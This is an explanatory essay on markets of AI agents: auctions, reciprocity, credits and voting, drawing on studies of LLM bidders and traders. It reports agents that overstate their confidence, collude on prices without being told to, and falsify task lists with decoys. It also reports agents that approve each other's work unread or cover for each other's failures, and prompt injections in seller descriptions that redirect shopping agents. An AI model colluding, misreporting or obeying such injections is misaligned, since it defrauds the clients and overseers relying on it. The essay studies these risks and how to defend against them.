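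The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and tools, but it suggests that the models' confidence depends too little on task difficulty. Opus 4.5's success rate was 54 points lower on the harder repairs, while its confidence was only 13 points lower. Gemini's confidence was higher on the tasks it usually failed. *Blind Spots* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks that agents do by typing commands. Predictions exceeded results by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and both gaps grew by 2 or 3 points on a harder set of tasks.

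If all agents exaggerated equally, the best one would still win. Auctions go wrong because some agents exaggerate more than others. To show this, Fradkin and Krishnan calculated what each model should bid if it receives payment only for success and pays a penalty for failure. With p as the model's stated chance of success, the lowest bid that avoids an expected loss is

bid = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

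Each model bid separately against a random price limit of up to $1, with the penalty set at $2. Gemini won 84.6% of these auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although both models could solve 80.6% of the tasks. The formula explains most of the difference. At its average confidence of 92.9%, Gemini would ask for about $0.15 plus its running costs. GPT-5.2, at 63.2%, would ask for about $1.16, above the maximum limit.

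Gemini's overconfidence was profitable here because the tasks were easy enough for it to complete. It earned $0.30 per task, while no other model earned more than $0.08. GPT-5.2 earned less than a cent per task, but could have earned $0.39 if it had correctly predicted which tasks it could solve.

In a second test, the six models competed for 50 repair tasks and could not test their work before submitting it. Gemini bid aggressively and won more work than its results justified, crowding out better models. This market solved 23 tasks, compared with 27 when another language model assigned the work. When each bidder first saw a summary of its own past results, the market solved 28. These differences may be noise, because an earlier run of the same market had solved 29.

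### Penalties and second opinions

If C is paid only for results, it can expect to lose money by lying about T3, and a penalty for failure would also deter liars with lower costs. But a penalty can't deter an agent that sincerely expects to succeed. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

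Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and roughly broke even. All the models remained overconfident even after seeing their failures. Their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, so the errors came from the estimates. A sincerely overconfident agent may therefore keep bidding until it runs out of money for deposits, leaving clients with failed tasks in the meantime.

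A client could ask other models for a second opinion, but they may make the same mistake. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before any work began, whether the attempt at each task would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Asking a reviewer to find bugs in the finished work, instead of asking whether it was correct, reduced the overestimate from 39 points to 26 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 in the one comparison that Kaddour and colleagues report. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new question lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and a statistical correction worked better. A review of finished work also comes too late to help choose a contractor.

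Agora, the auction system from the previous section, applies its correction before awarding a task. Zhou and colleagues fit the correction separately to different groups of tasks, which should help when a model is overconfident only about some kinds of work. But the client needs past results from similar tasks to fit the correction. They attribute Agora's small gains on scientific programming to a correction fitted on competition programming.

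### Bid rigging

An agent that knows its costs perfectly can still cheat by coordinating with other bidders. In the second-price auction for T2, B wins and receives C's bid of 5. Suppose C secretly agrees to bid 20. The second-lowest bid is now A's bid of 6, so B receives 6. If A also joins the agreement, B receives the lower of whatever A and C choose to bid.

| Bidders in the agreement | B receives, no price cap | B receives, price cap of 8 |
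|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| B and C | 6 | 6 |
| A, B and C | 20, if A and C both bid 20 | 8 |

The firm pays for all of B's extra profit. B can share the profit with C, which gives up nothing because it would have lost the auction anyway. The task still goes to the agent that can do it at the lowest cost, and the total amount of work doesn't change, so a client that checks only which agent did each task wouldn't notice the collusion.

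A cap limits the damage only if the firm sets it well, and the firm doesn't know B's cost. With a cap of 4, B would still accept, and the firm would pay less than it would to honest bidders. With a cap of 2.5, nobody would bid. The firm could safely set the cap at what it would cost to do T2 itself, but A, B and C together could then push the price up to that level.

The second-price rule also makes this agreement easy to keep. If C breaks its promise and bids its true cost of 5, B still wins and C gains nothing. C could win only by bidding below 3, and it would then lose money on the work. Bhatt and colleagues list collusion among the known weaknesses of VCG, the general version of the rule.

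Breaking the agreement is more tempting if the client pays the winner what it asked for. B then has to ask for 8 to collect 8, so C can undercut it by asking for 7 and make a profit of 2. To maintain the agreement, the agents need a way to catch and punish any agent that breaks it. Sealed bids make this harder, because B can't see C's lower bid in time to respond. But if the client publishes all the bids afterwards, the agents can see who broke the agreement and retaliate in the next auction.

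Agents that often bid against each other can also divide the tasks among themselves. A takes T1, B takes T2 and C takes T3, and each bids high on the other two. If each task is capped at 8, each agent can charge 8 for its own task, so the firm pays 24 instead of 14, although the work still costs 9. The agents may not have to discuss this. If C bids low on B's task one month and B responds by bidding low on C's the next, both may learn to stop undercutting each other.

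### High prices without instructions to collude

In 2020, before researchers tested language models, Calvano and colleagues showed in experiments that simple programs learning by trial and error could settle on prices above the competitive level when they competed repeatedly (as described in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026).

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models in markets with only a few sellers quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes to seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. The researchers identified price-war concerns as one cause. An agent might avoid undercutting a rival because it expects the rival to respond. The results also extended to auctions,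 the setting closest to a task market.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested whether language models running firms would divide up a market. It used a version of Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and total supply determines the price. The firms could sell several products, and the models did divide the market. The equivalent in the running example would be each agent keeping to its own task.

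A price above cost doesn't prove that agents have colluded. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), language-model agents with similar skills but different costs and prompts sold their work in a series of auctions. They could profit without colluding because competition between them was imperfect. If the firm paid the asking price for T2, for example, B could ask for 4.9 without any agreement, because C can't profitably ask for less than 5. To recognise collusion, a client would have to know what independent bidders would have charged, which depends on costs it can't see.

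This also makes the problem hard to regulate. A ban on telling agents to collude wouldn't have affected the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments. A client can write its own agent's instructions, but not those of the contractors' agents. It can still set a cap, keep the bids private and invite new bidders.

### Persuading the buyer's agent

A seller can also target the agent that makes the choice. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. Some agents shopped on behalf of customers, and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The shopping agents could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

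Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An order that met all of these requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and the customer gained that value minus the price paid. Any other order was worth nothing to the customer. When the market showed the shopping agents the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

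Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw, and they may have picked less suitable ones from longer lists.

All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, and they seldom chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, in its most balanced result, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but otherwise a business gains more from answering quickly than from improving its price or service. In the running example, a client that accepts the first offer for T2 might hire A at a cost of 6, although B could do the work for 3.

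Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses put manipulative claims in their descriptions, including invented awards and customer reviews, and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, either a simple order to choose the business or a fake emergency message that told agents to avoid its competitors.

| Shopping agent's model | Effect of manipulation |
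|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, except from the stronger prompt injection |
| GPT-4o | Large, especially from prompt injection |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Large, including from invented awards and reviews |

With the most vulnerable models, prompt injection often sent every payment to the manipulative business, however good its honest competitors' offers were. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and neither buyers nor sellers could learn from experience during the test. Real sellers could keep changing their claims until they found one that worked.

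### When one side has a better negotiator

An agent may get better terms by bargaining better, without making any false claims. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval.

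Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Employees exchanged goods according to only one run, an all-Opus run in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Stronger agents got better terms. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. These price estimates cover only completed deals, so part of the difference could come from Opus finding better opportunities.

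The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This difference could easily be chance, and a group this small might not reveal a modest preference. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

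The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings and had little reason to cheat one another. Tomašev et al., writing about agent economies, cite an earlier study in which more capable assistants also negotiated better deals. They warn that this advantage could grow if agents negotiate constantly and at high speed.

Both experiments involve goods or services with a description and a price, and neither measures how well anyone did a job. A buyer can compare a bike with its description before the sale, but a client has to choose a contractor before the result of the task exists, which makes false claims harder to check. Invented reviews might therefore be more effective in a task market, though neither experiment tested this. An orchestrator that hires contractors by exchanging messages with them could show the same bias towards early offers.

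A task market can avoid some of this by relying less on conversation. Bids in the Contract Net already have set contents and a deadline, so ordinary software could compare them without showing a language model the bidders' sales talk. A second-price auction also removes haggling over price, where Opus had its advantage.

### Which defence stops which cheat

| Defence | Cheat it stops | What it doesn't stop |
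|---|---|---|
| Payment on results | Collecting a fee for work the agent can't do | Taking a job for the access that comes with it |
| Deposit, lost on failure | Bidding on work the agent expects to fail | Sincere overconfidence |
| Price cap | Raising the price without limit when all bidders collude | Collusion below the cap |
| Sealed bids | Watching rivals' bids and responding to them | An agreement made before the auction |
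| Fixed bid form and deadline | Winning by sales talk or by answering first | False numbers on the form |

A defence against one kind of cheating can make another kind easier. Deposits keep out agents that can't afford them, and collusion is easier with fewer bidders. If a deposit kept A out of the auction for T2, C's promise to bid 20 would be enough to raise B's payment from 5 to the cap of 8.

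## Reciprocity: how agents swap tasks and return favours

Agents without money for a deposit can still work for one another by trading favours. But one agent usually has to help first, and it may never get anything back.

### Three favours in a circle

Take the earlier case in which A holds T3, B holds T1 and C holds T2, and only a three-way exchange can lower the total from 14 hours to 9. If A and B simply traded, A's work would fall from 5 hours to 2, but B's would rise from 4 to 7, so B would refuse. The three-way exchange consists of three favours:

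| Favour | Hours the helper spends | Hours the other agent saves |
|---|---|---|
| A does T1 for B | 2 | 4 |
| B does T2 for C | 3 | 5 |
| C does T3 for A | 4 | 5 |

A ends up 3 hours better off, and B and C gain 1 hour each. But A helps B and gets its own help from C. Under direct reciprocity, where agents help only those that help them, none of them has a reason to help first. Having B repay A would also waste time, because A's only task, T3, takes B 7 hours and A only 5.

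The three agents could sign a single agreement that covers all the favours. If they help one at a time, each can refuse to help once it has received its own favour. Suppose A does T1, and B then refuses to help C. B has saved 4 hours instead of 1, and A has lost 2 hours unless C helps it anyway.

Agents can keep the circle of favours going either by helping those known to have helped others, which is indirect reciprocity, or by paying for favours with credits. A single credit is enough here. B gives it to A for doing T1, A gives it to C for T3, and C gives it back to B for T2.

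### A rule for deciding whether to help

Direct favours can still work when the same two agents often need each other's help. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied in the 1980s. An agent using it cooperates with another if the other cooperated last time.

Sen (1996) objects in *Reciprocity* that tit-for-tat ignores the size of a favour. Someone who once spent five minutes collecting your photographs could ask you for a two-hour lift to the airport, and then ask again the next day. The strategy also depends on the first move, because if everyone starts by refusing, nobody ever helps.

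Sen's agents instead keep a running balance with each of the others. The balance is what the agent has saved through the other's help, minus what it has spent helping the other. It then agrees to a request with probability

Pr(help) = 1 / (1 + exp((x − β × average − balance) / τ))

Here x is the extra cost of the favour and "average" is the agent's usual cost per task. A higher β makes the agent more likely to help any other agent, including strangers, and a lower τ makes its decisions less random. Because the rule involves chance, some agents will help before anyone has helped them.

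With Sen's values of β = 0.5 and τ = 0.75, an agent whose tasks cost it 4 on average has a 50% chance of doing a stranger a favour that costs 2. If the stranger doesn't return the favour, the balance falls to −2 and the chance of a second such favour drops to 6.5%. After two unreturned favours, the chance is about 0.5%.

The rule doesn't help much with the circle. If all three agents are strangers, there is a 50% chance that A helps B, a 21% chance that B helps C and a 6.5% chance that C helps A. All three favours happen less than 1% of the time. Even if C helps A, A's balance with B stays negative, because each balance covers only one pair.

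Sen tested the rule on up to 100 simulated couriers that delivered parcels from a depot along four roads. If two couriers were about to take the same road, one could ask the other to carry its parcel too. Couriers that always agreed to help travelled about a third less than couriers that worked alone. Those that followed Sen's rule did almost as well.

Sen then added selfish couriers, which asked for help but never gave any. In a group of 25 selfish couriers and 75 that followed the rule, the selfish ones did better when there were few parcels, because each could get a little help from many others before it owed them too much for them to keep helping. With more parcels, the selfish couriers ran out of willing helpers, while the others went on helping one another. A selfish agent therefore has more agents to exploit in a larger group, and an agent that can change its name can start again with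 a balance of zero.

Tit-for-tat couriers had lower costs on average, by less than 5%, but they shared the work much less evenly.

Sen's results assume that a favour always saves more effort than it takes, and that both sides agree on how much effort it took. These assumptions may not hold for agents from different firms. If the first fails, an agent that is owed a favour might hand over a task that it could do with less effort itself. The second could fail because an agent exaggerates its effort to be owed more in return.

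### Helping agents that have helped others

Sen's couriers didn't tell one another who had refused to help. Sen suggests that if they had, selfish couriers couldn't have exploited one courier after another. Sharing this information is the basis of indirect reciprocity, which Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested with language models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*.

The simplest version gives each agent an image score, which rises when it helps and falls when it refuses. Agents help only those with a high enough score. A selfish agent may still get help from those that don't know its score, so helping is worthwhile only if

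q × b > c

where q is the chance that others know the agent's score, b is the value of the help it could receive and c is the cost of the help it gives. In the circle, A spends 2 hours to save 5, so it has reason to help if q is above 40%. B spends 3 to save 4 and needs q to be above 75%, while C spends 4 to save 5 and needs 80%. If records are patchy, C is therefore the likeliest to drop out.

A weakness of image scores is that an agent lowers its own score by refusing to help a selfish one, even though refusing was the right thing to do. Agents that help everyone avoid this penalty, and they do just as well when no agent is selfish. But if they become common, selfish agents can exploit them. More elaborate rules also consider the recipient's reputation, so an agent with a good reputation keeps it after refusing to help one with a bad reputation.

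Language models trained to be helpful could cause the same problem as agents that help everyone. An assistant that never turns down a request helps all its neighbours, including those that give nothing back.

Vallinder and Hughes used the donor game, a standard test of indirect reciprocity. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In each round, the agents met in random pairs. One agent in each pair could donate some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. Donors saw how the recipient had behaved recently. No two agents met more than once, so no agent could return a favour directly. The agents didn't know when the game would end.

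Each agent wrote a strategy before playing. After 12 rounds, the richer half stayed on and new agents replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations to imitate how users and developers replace agents that do badly.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more on average than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than GPT-4o groups. The Claude agents developed increasingly detailed ways to reward donors and punish free riders, and some considered how a recipient's earlier partners had treated others. GPT-4o agents became less trusting over the generations, while Gemini's strategies changed little. When agents could also pay to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited.

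Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending partly on the strategies that the first generation happened to write. All three models date from 2024, so their ranking is now mostly of historical interest. But the variation suggests that a single test of one group of agents may not predict how the next group will behave.

### Reasoning and free riding

A model that reasons more carefully may be less willing to help. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested this in a public goods game, in which each player in a group of four can add money to a shared pot or keep it. The pot is doubled and divided equally, so a player who puts in 1 gets back only 0.5, and the other three get 0.5 each. If everyone contributes, everyone doubles their money, but each player does better by keeping its own money.

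GPT-4o played this game once per trial, with 100 trials for each set-up. When it worked through five or six steps of reasoning before deciding, its rate of contributing fell by about 60%. The rate didn't recover with more steps, and with 15 the model contributed in a third of the trials. Asking it to reflect on its answer also made it less cooperative.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. These findings matter for agents because developers use reasoning to make models better at long tasks, and those models may have to decide whether to help each other.

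In a game played only once, keeping the money is the selfish player's best choice, so a model that reaches that answer has made no mistake. The result doesn't show that it would also refuse favours to agents it will meet again. A firm can make refusal less attractive by keeping the same agents together for longer or by letting them see one another's records. It can also instruct its own agents to help, but not agents that belong to someone else.

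### Paying for favours with credits

Credits remove the need to remember who helped whom. An agent that has a credit must have earned it or received it at the start, so the others can help it without knowing its history. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, study how many credits a group needs. (Scrip is money that works only within one group.)

The Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, a group of parents in Washington, paid one another in coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. At one point, many couples wanted to save coupons for later, so they stayed at home and looked for babysitting work. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so there was little work. The co-op tried requiring members to go out, which failed, and then issued more coupons, which worked. Eventually it issued so many that most couples had all they needed and nobody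 wanted to babysit.

In Kash and colleagues' model, one agent at a time asks for help and must pay one credit for it. The system picks a helper at random from the volunteers. A sensible agent volunteers only while it has fewer than a certain number of credits, because helping takes effort now, while the credit it earns is of no use until the agent would otherwise have run out.

Suppose B can earn a credit by spending 3 hours on T2, and can later use it to save 4 hours. If B values savings 5% less for each month it has to wait, a credit used n months from now is worth 4 × 0.95^n hours today. This is more than the 3 hours B spends if the wait is five months or less. If B already has enough credits to last longer than five months, it should turn the work down.

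The number of credits then determines how often agents can get help. The table shows the results of Kash and colleagues' formula for a large group of identical agents that each stop working once they have 4 credits.

| Average credits per agent | Agents with no credits | Agents willing to work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 95% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Adding credits helps at first because more agents can afford to make requests. At an average of 4 credits per agent, everyone has reached the limit and all work stops. Real agents would also change their limits as credits became more plentiful, so the system could collapse before then. The best supply is just below the point of collapse, which makes it risky to aim for.

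Some agents don't follow this pattern. Altruists work without payment, which has the same effect as adding credits. A few of them make everyone better off, but too many can lead the others to stop working. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, 1% of users answered half of all requests. Hoarders collect credits and don't spend them, which has the same effect as removing credits. A system would have to allow for both altruists and hoarders if it mixed agents that work only for credits with language models trained to be helpful.

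With a fixed price per task, agents will also compete for short tasks and avoid long ones. In the circle, A earns a credit for 2 hours of work, while C has to work 4 hours for one. The babysitters avoided this problem by pricing their coupons in time. But software agents paid by the hour would have a reason to work slowly or overstate their hours.

Credits can also reward false claims about ability. If agents prefer to send requests to fast helpers, slow helpers have a strong incentive to lie about their speed, even for work where speed doesn't matter. Some people will cheat even for a score they can't spend. Kash and colleagues cite SETI@home, where volunteers lent their computers to the search for extraterrestrial signals and some returned fake results to climb the rankings.

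Collusion does less harm here than in an auction. Agents can't raise the price, because it is fixed, but a group can pool its credits so that a member with none can still get help. The group's members then work less often, which leaves more paid work for everyone else. Kash and colleagues suggest that lending credits would bring similar benefits, if the designer could prevent abuse. But if a system is already close to the limit, pooling may make it collapse, because some agents stop looking for work.

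### Data and access as favours

An agent can also do a favour by sharing something it already has. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes two agents that query the same staff database. One wants all the women at a company who earn over $50,000, and the other wants all those with more than ten years' service. Both first need a list of the company's female employees. One agent can fetch it and give the other a copy, which saves a second search.

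Copying uses almost none of an agent's resources, which makes the trade easy but also dangerous. Under Sen's rule, with the same values as before, an agent would agree to a stranger's request 93.5% of the time if the favour used none of its resources. It might share a customer list just as readily, because the rule includes only the resources the agent itself gives up, not the harm to the customers or to the firm that owns the list.

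A favour that goes wrong is also harder to fix when it involves data than when it involves a task. C can redo T2 if B does it badly, but if B misuses the customer list, C can't take back what B has read. B's promise to return the favour doesn't protect C if B's aim from the start was to get the list.

Agents should therefore be free to trade effort, but they should trade permissions only if someone with authority has allowed it. For example, if Ines lets C pass on its access to her work calendar, B and C can trade that access but no other. The calendar service should still check B's permission, because C may have a reason to share Ines's data too freely.

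Favours also make the confused deputy problem worse. If B can send mail and C can't, C can offer to do some of B's work in return for B sending a message, so B gains from helping.

### Swapping tasks under a binding agreement

Agents don't have to worry about unreturned favours if they agree on the whole exchange beforehand and something outside them enforces it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein worked out how two agents could do this without money. Each agent has a list of tasks, and they negotiate over who will do which. An agent's gain is how much less work it ends up doing than its original list required. If they can't agree, each does its own tasks.

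In one procedure, both agents make an offer at the same time. In each later round, an agent must either repeat its offer or concede something. If neither concedes, the talks end and each agent keeps its own tasks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein want the outcome to maximise the product of the two agents' gains, a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. A deal that gives each agent a gain of 3 has a product of 9, so it beats one with gains of 5 and 1, which has a product of 5.

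The theory assumes that every agent needs the same effort for a given set of tasks, so its gains come from tasks that overlap or are quicker to do together, whereas the gains in the running example come from differences in ability. The theory also covers only two agents, so it doesn't solve the problem of the circle. Here, it mainly shows how an agent can lie about what it has to do, even when everyone knows how much effort each task takes.

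An agent can lie about its task list in three ways. It can hide a task, claim a phantom task that doesn't exist, or invent a decoy, a false task that it can produce if someone asks to see it. When the tasks are letter deliveries, a phantom letter is exposed when another agent offers to deliver it, but an agent can make a decoy just by writing a letter.

One of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's cases shows how these lies work. Suppose agents A and B each have a letter for a bank and a letter for a shop. The round trip is 4 km to the bank and 2 km to the shop, which is in the other direction. Each agent would travel 6 km alone. If each goes to only one place and delivers both letters there, the one that goes to the shop saves 4 km and the other saves 2 km. They toss a coin to decide who goes to the shop, so each saves 3 km on average.

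A can do better by falsely claiming to have a letter for a farm beyond the shop, a round trip of 8 km. B won't agree to go there, because it could deliver its own letters in 6 km. The best deal therefore sends A to the shop and the farm, and B to the bank. A actually goes only as far as the shop and saves 4 km for certain.

Hiding the shop letter works too. A then appears to need only a 4 km trip to the bank. The deal with the highest product sends A to the shop and B to the bank, since each appears to save 2 km. A delivers its hidden letter at the shop and again actually saves 4 km.

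A different type of deal removes the advantage. In an all-or-nothing deal, one agent delivers everything and the other stays at home, and they draw lots to decide which. To give both agents the same apparent gain, A must do all the work with probability

p = 1/2 + (c_A − c_B) / (2 × c_all)

where c_A and c_B are the costs of the lists that the agents declare, and c_all is the cost of doing everything on both lists. If both are honest, p is 1/2. If A invents the farm letter, its declared cost rises to 12 and p rises to 3/4, so it will probably have to do B's work as well as its own. If A hides the shop letter, p falls to 1/3, but whenever B does the round, A still has to make its own trip to the shop.

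| What A declares | A's average saving if they divide the places | A's average saving with an all-or-nothing deal |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3 km | 3 km |
| Everything except the shop letter | 4 km | 2.67 km |
| A phantom letter for the farm | 4 km | 1.5 km |
| A decoy letter for the farm | 4 km | 1.5 km |

A would also face a one-in-four chance of having to hand over the phantom letter.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that, with all-or-nothing deals, agents gain nothing from any such lie in "concave" problems, where a task never adds more work to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. Shared database queries are concave, and so are deliveries on roads that branch but never form a loop. On roads with loops, agents still gain nothing by hiding tasks, and a large enough penalty deters phantoms, but agents can gain from decoys.

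In one example of a decoy, A's round takes 6 units of work, B's takes 4 and a combined round takes 7. If both agents are honest, each saves 1.5. A then writes an extra letter to a place already on its own route, so the work it declares doesn't change, but the letter would add 2 to the combined round. A's average saving rises to 1.72 and B's falls to 0.5. A doesn't need to know B's list to do this. If it knows that its own round takes more work than B's, it can choose a decoy that may raise its saving and can't lower it.

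Language-model agents can probably produce decoys more easily than postmen can, because they can quickly write a plausible request for an unnecessary report. A client could limit this by recording each task when it assigns it and letting agents trade only recorded tasks. The record would also reveal hidden tasks.

All-or-nothing deals also have practical drawbacks. One agent does all the work, so the job may finish later. In the example, the agents could have finished after 4 km of travel by dividing the places, but a single agent has to travel 6 km. The agent that loses the draw also needs access to everything on both lists. If A can read salaries and B can read medical records, the firm may accept a rule that sometimes rewards lying rather than let either agent read both.

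### Trading approvals and good marks

Agents that check each other's work can trade favours by approving it unread. Suppose B checks C's expense list and C checks B's review of suppliers' bills. Each check takes an hour and saves the firm more than that on average. If B and C approve each other's work unread, each saves an hour and gets a clean record, while the firm pays for the errors.

Two agents that check each other's work could both lower their standards without discussing it if each becomes more lenient after receiving an easy check, as Sen's rule would suggest. Agents can cover for each other's failures in the same way. For example, agent B says nothing about agent C's missing receipts, and C later says nothing about a bill that B forgot.

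To detect an exchange of favours, a researcher could vary how generously C marks B and see whether B's marks for C change. Leniency alone isn't proof of an exchange. Seymour Cash was lenient in Anthropic's shop experiment, but the published account doesn't suggest that it was lenient to get anything from Claudius in return. Two copies of one model may also approve each other's work because they make the same mistakes. The donor and public goods games don't measure this behaviour, because their players never judge anyone's work.

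Inflated scores do more damage when they decide who gets the next task. Suppose four agents score every plan from 0 to 5, including their own, as in SALE, and the plan with the highest average wins. A plan that deserves a 3 averages 3.5 if its author gives it a 5. If a friendly colleague also gives it a 5, the average rises to 4, and it beats a rival's honestly scored plan that deserves a 3.8.

Barring pairs of agents from checking each other stops an agent from repaying its own checker directly. But if A checks B, B checks C and C checks A, easy approvals can still go round the circle, as the three tasks did. Choosing checkers at random and hiding the author's name would make it harder to direct favours to a particular agent, although an agent might recognise a colleague's style.

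The orchestrator can also test the checkers by giving them reports with planted errors. This catches an agent that approves everything, whether as a favour or from carelessness. The test works less well if the checker can recognise C's reports and is lenient only with those, so the planted errors have to appear in reports that look as if C wrote them.

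## Voting: how agents decide together who acts and who may

Agents that score one another's plans are already voting, because the scores determine who gets the next task. They can also vote directly on a plan that divides the work, on a leader who then assigns it, or on whether one of them may take a particular action. These votes need different rules. Agents that vote on a plan have opposing interests, since each would rather someone else did the work. When they elect a leader, agreeing on someone may matter more than whom they choose. A vote on an action has to work even if some of the voters are dishonest.

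### How two agents can outvote the third

Suppose A, B and C decide by majority vote who does the three tasks. A and B can vote to give all three to C, which takes 15 hours instead of the minimum of 9. Compared with the 9-hour allocation, A saves 2 hours and B saves 3, while C works 11 hours more. A and B can outvote C despite its larger loss because each vote counts equally, however much the agent gains or loses.

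If the agents can pay one another, C can buy B's vote for the allocation that takes the fewest total hours. B saves only 3 hours by leaving everything to C, so a payment worth 4 hours would be enough, and C would still be 7 hours better off. But A and B would then have a reason to keep proposing bad plans so that C pays them to stop.

Requiring a unanimous vote would also protect C. The three-way exchange from the previous section would pass, since all three agents end up with less work. But any one of them could refuse to agree until the others offered it a better deal.

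Majority voting may not even produce a stable result. Consider three plans that each leave one agent idle:

| Plan | A's hours | B's hours | C's hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: B does T2, C does T1 and T3 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 2: A does T1 and T2, C does T3 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 3: A does T1, B does T2 and T3 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 12 |

Agents B and C prefer Plan 2 to Plan 1, A and C prefer Plan 3 to Plan 2, and A and B prefer Plan 1 to Plan 3. Whichever plan the agents adopt, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785.

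An agent that sets the order of the votes can exploit the cycle by saving its preferred plan for last, because the plan left out of the first vote always beats the winner of that vote. If A set the order, it would save Plan 1 until last and do no work. Adding the cheapest allocation to the choices wouldn't resolve the cycle, because it ties with each of the three plans, with one agent for it, one against and one indifferent.

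### Electing a leader

Agents can avoid voting on every plan by electing a leader to assign the work. Computer scientists have long used elections more narrowly, to choose which of several computers with copies of the same database sets the order of changes. Only one should lead, because two leaders could put the changes in different orders, but it matters little which computer it is.

Hector Garcia-Molina described a simple method in *Elections in a Distributed Computing System* (1982). Each computer has a number. When a computer notices that the leader has stopped answering, it contacts every computer with a higher number. If one of them answers, that one takes over the election. If none does, the computer that contacted them announces that it is the new leader. The working computer with the highest number always wins, whatever its abilities.

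Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, elects a leader by vote. Each computer waits a random time for a signal from the leader. If no signal comes, it becomes a candidate, starts a new numbered term and requests votes from the others. Each computer has one vote per term, which goes to the first candidate to request it whose records are at least as up to date as its own. A candidate needs votes from a majority of all the computers, so two candidates can't win the same term. A group of five computers can still elect a leader after two have failed. Raft is designed for computers that may crash but don't send false messages.

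Language-model agents can struggle with the same problem. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents choose a leader from among themselves. Any choice was acceptable, and the group succeeded once one candidate had at least 75% of the votes. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others.

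When agents could see labels giving each agent's model family, they split into factions by family, although nothing rewarded them for it. They needed 1.4 times as many rounds and generated 1.8 times as many tokens as groups without labels. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them or used colours instead of family names. In a second game, where agents had to vote members out, groups of 12 with labels succeeded 61% as often as groups without them. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while letting the orchestrator keep them. If any leader will do, the agents could also follow Raft and vote for whoever asks first.

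A firm that wants the most capable leader needs voters who can recognise ability and understand what they are voting on. Claudius misunderstood a vote when it confused naming a chief executive with choosing one. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested elections in groups of five agents playing a public goods game, in which the shared pool grew by 60%. An elected manager saw how much each agent had contributed and could reward or punish them. The agents voted again every five rounds.

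Groups that ran on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, when Claude and Grok took the post from each other. Managers won with the largest share of the vote because the challengers split the opposition, not because the managers were especially popular. A runoff between the top two candidates might have changed some results, but the study didn't include one.

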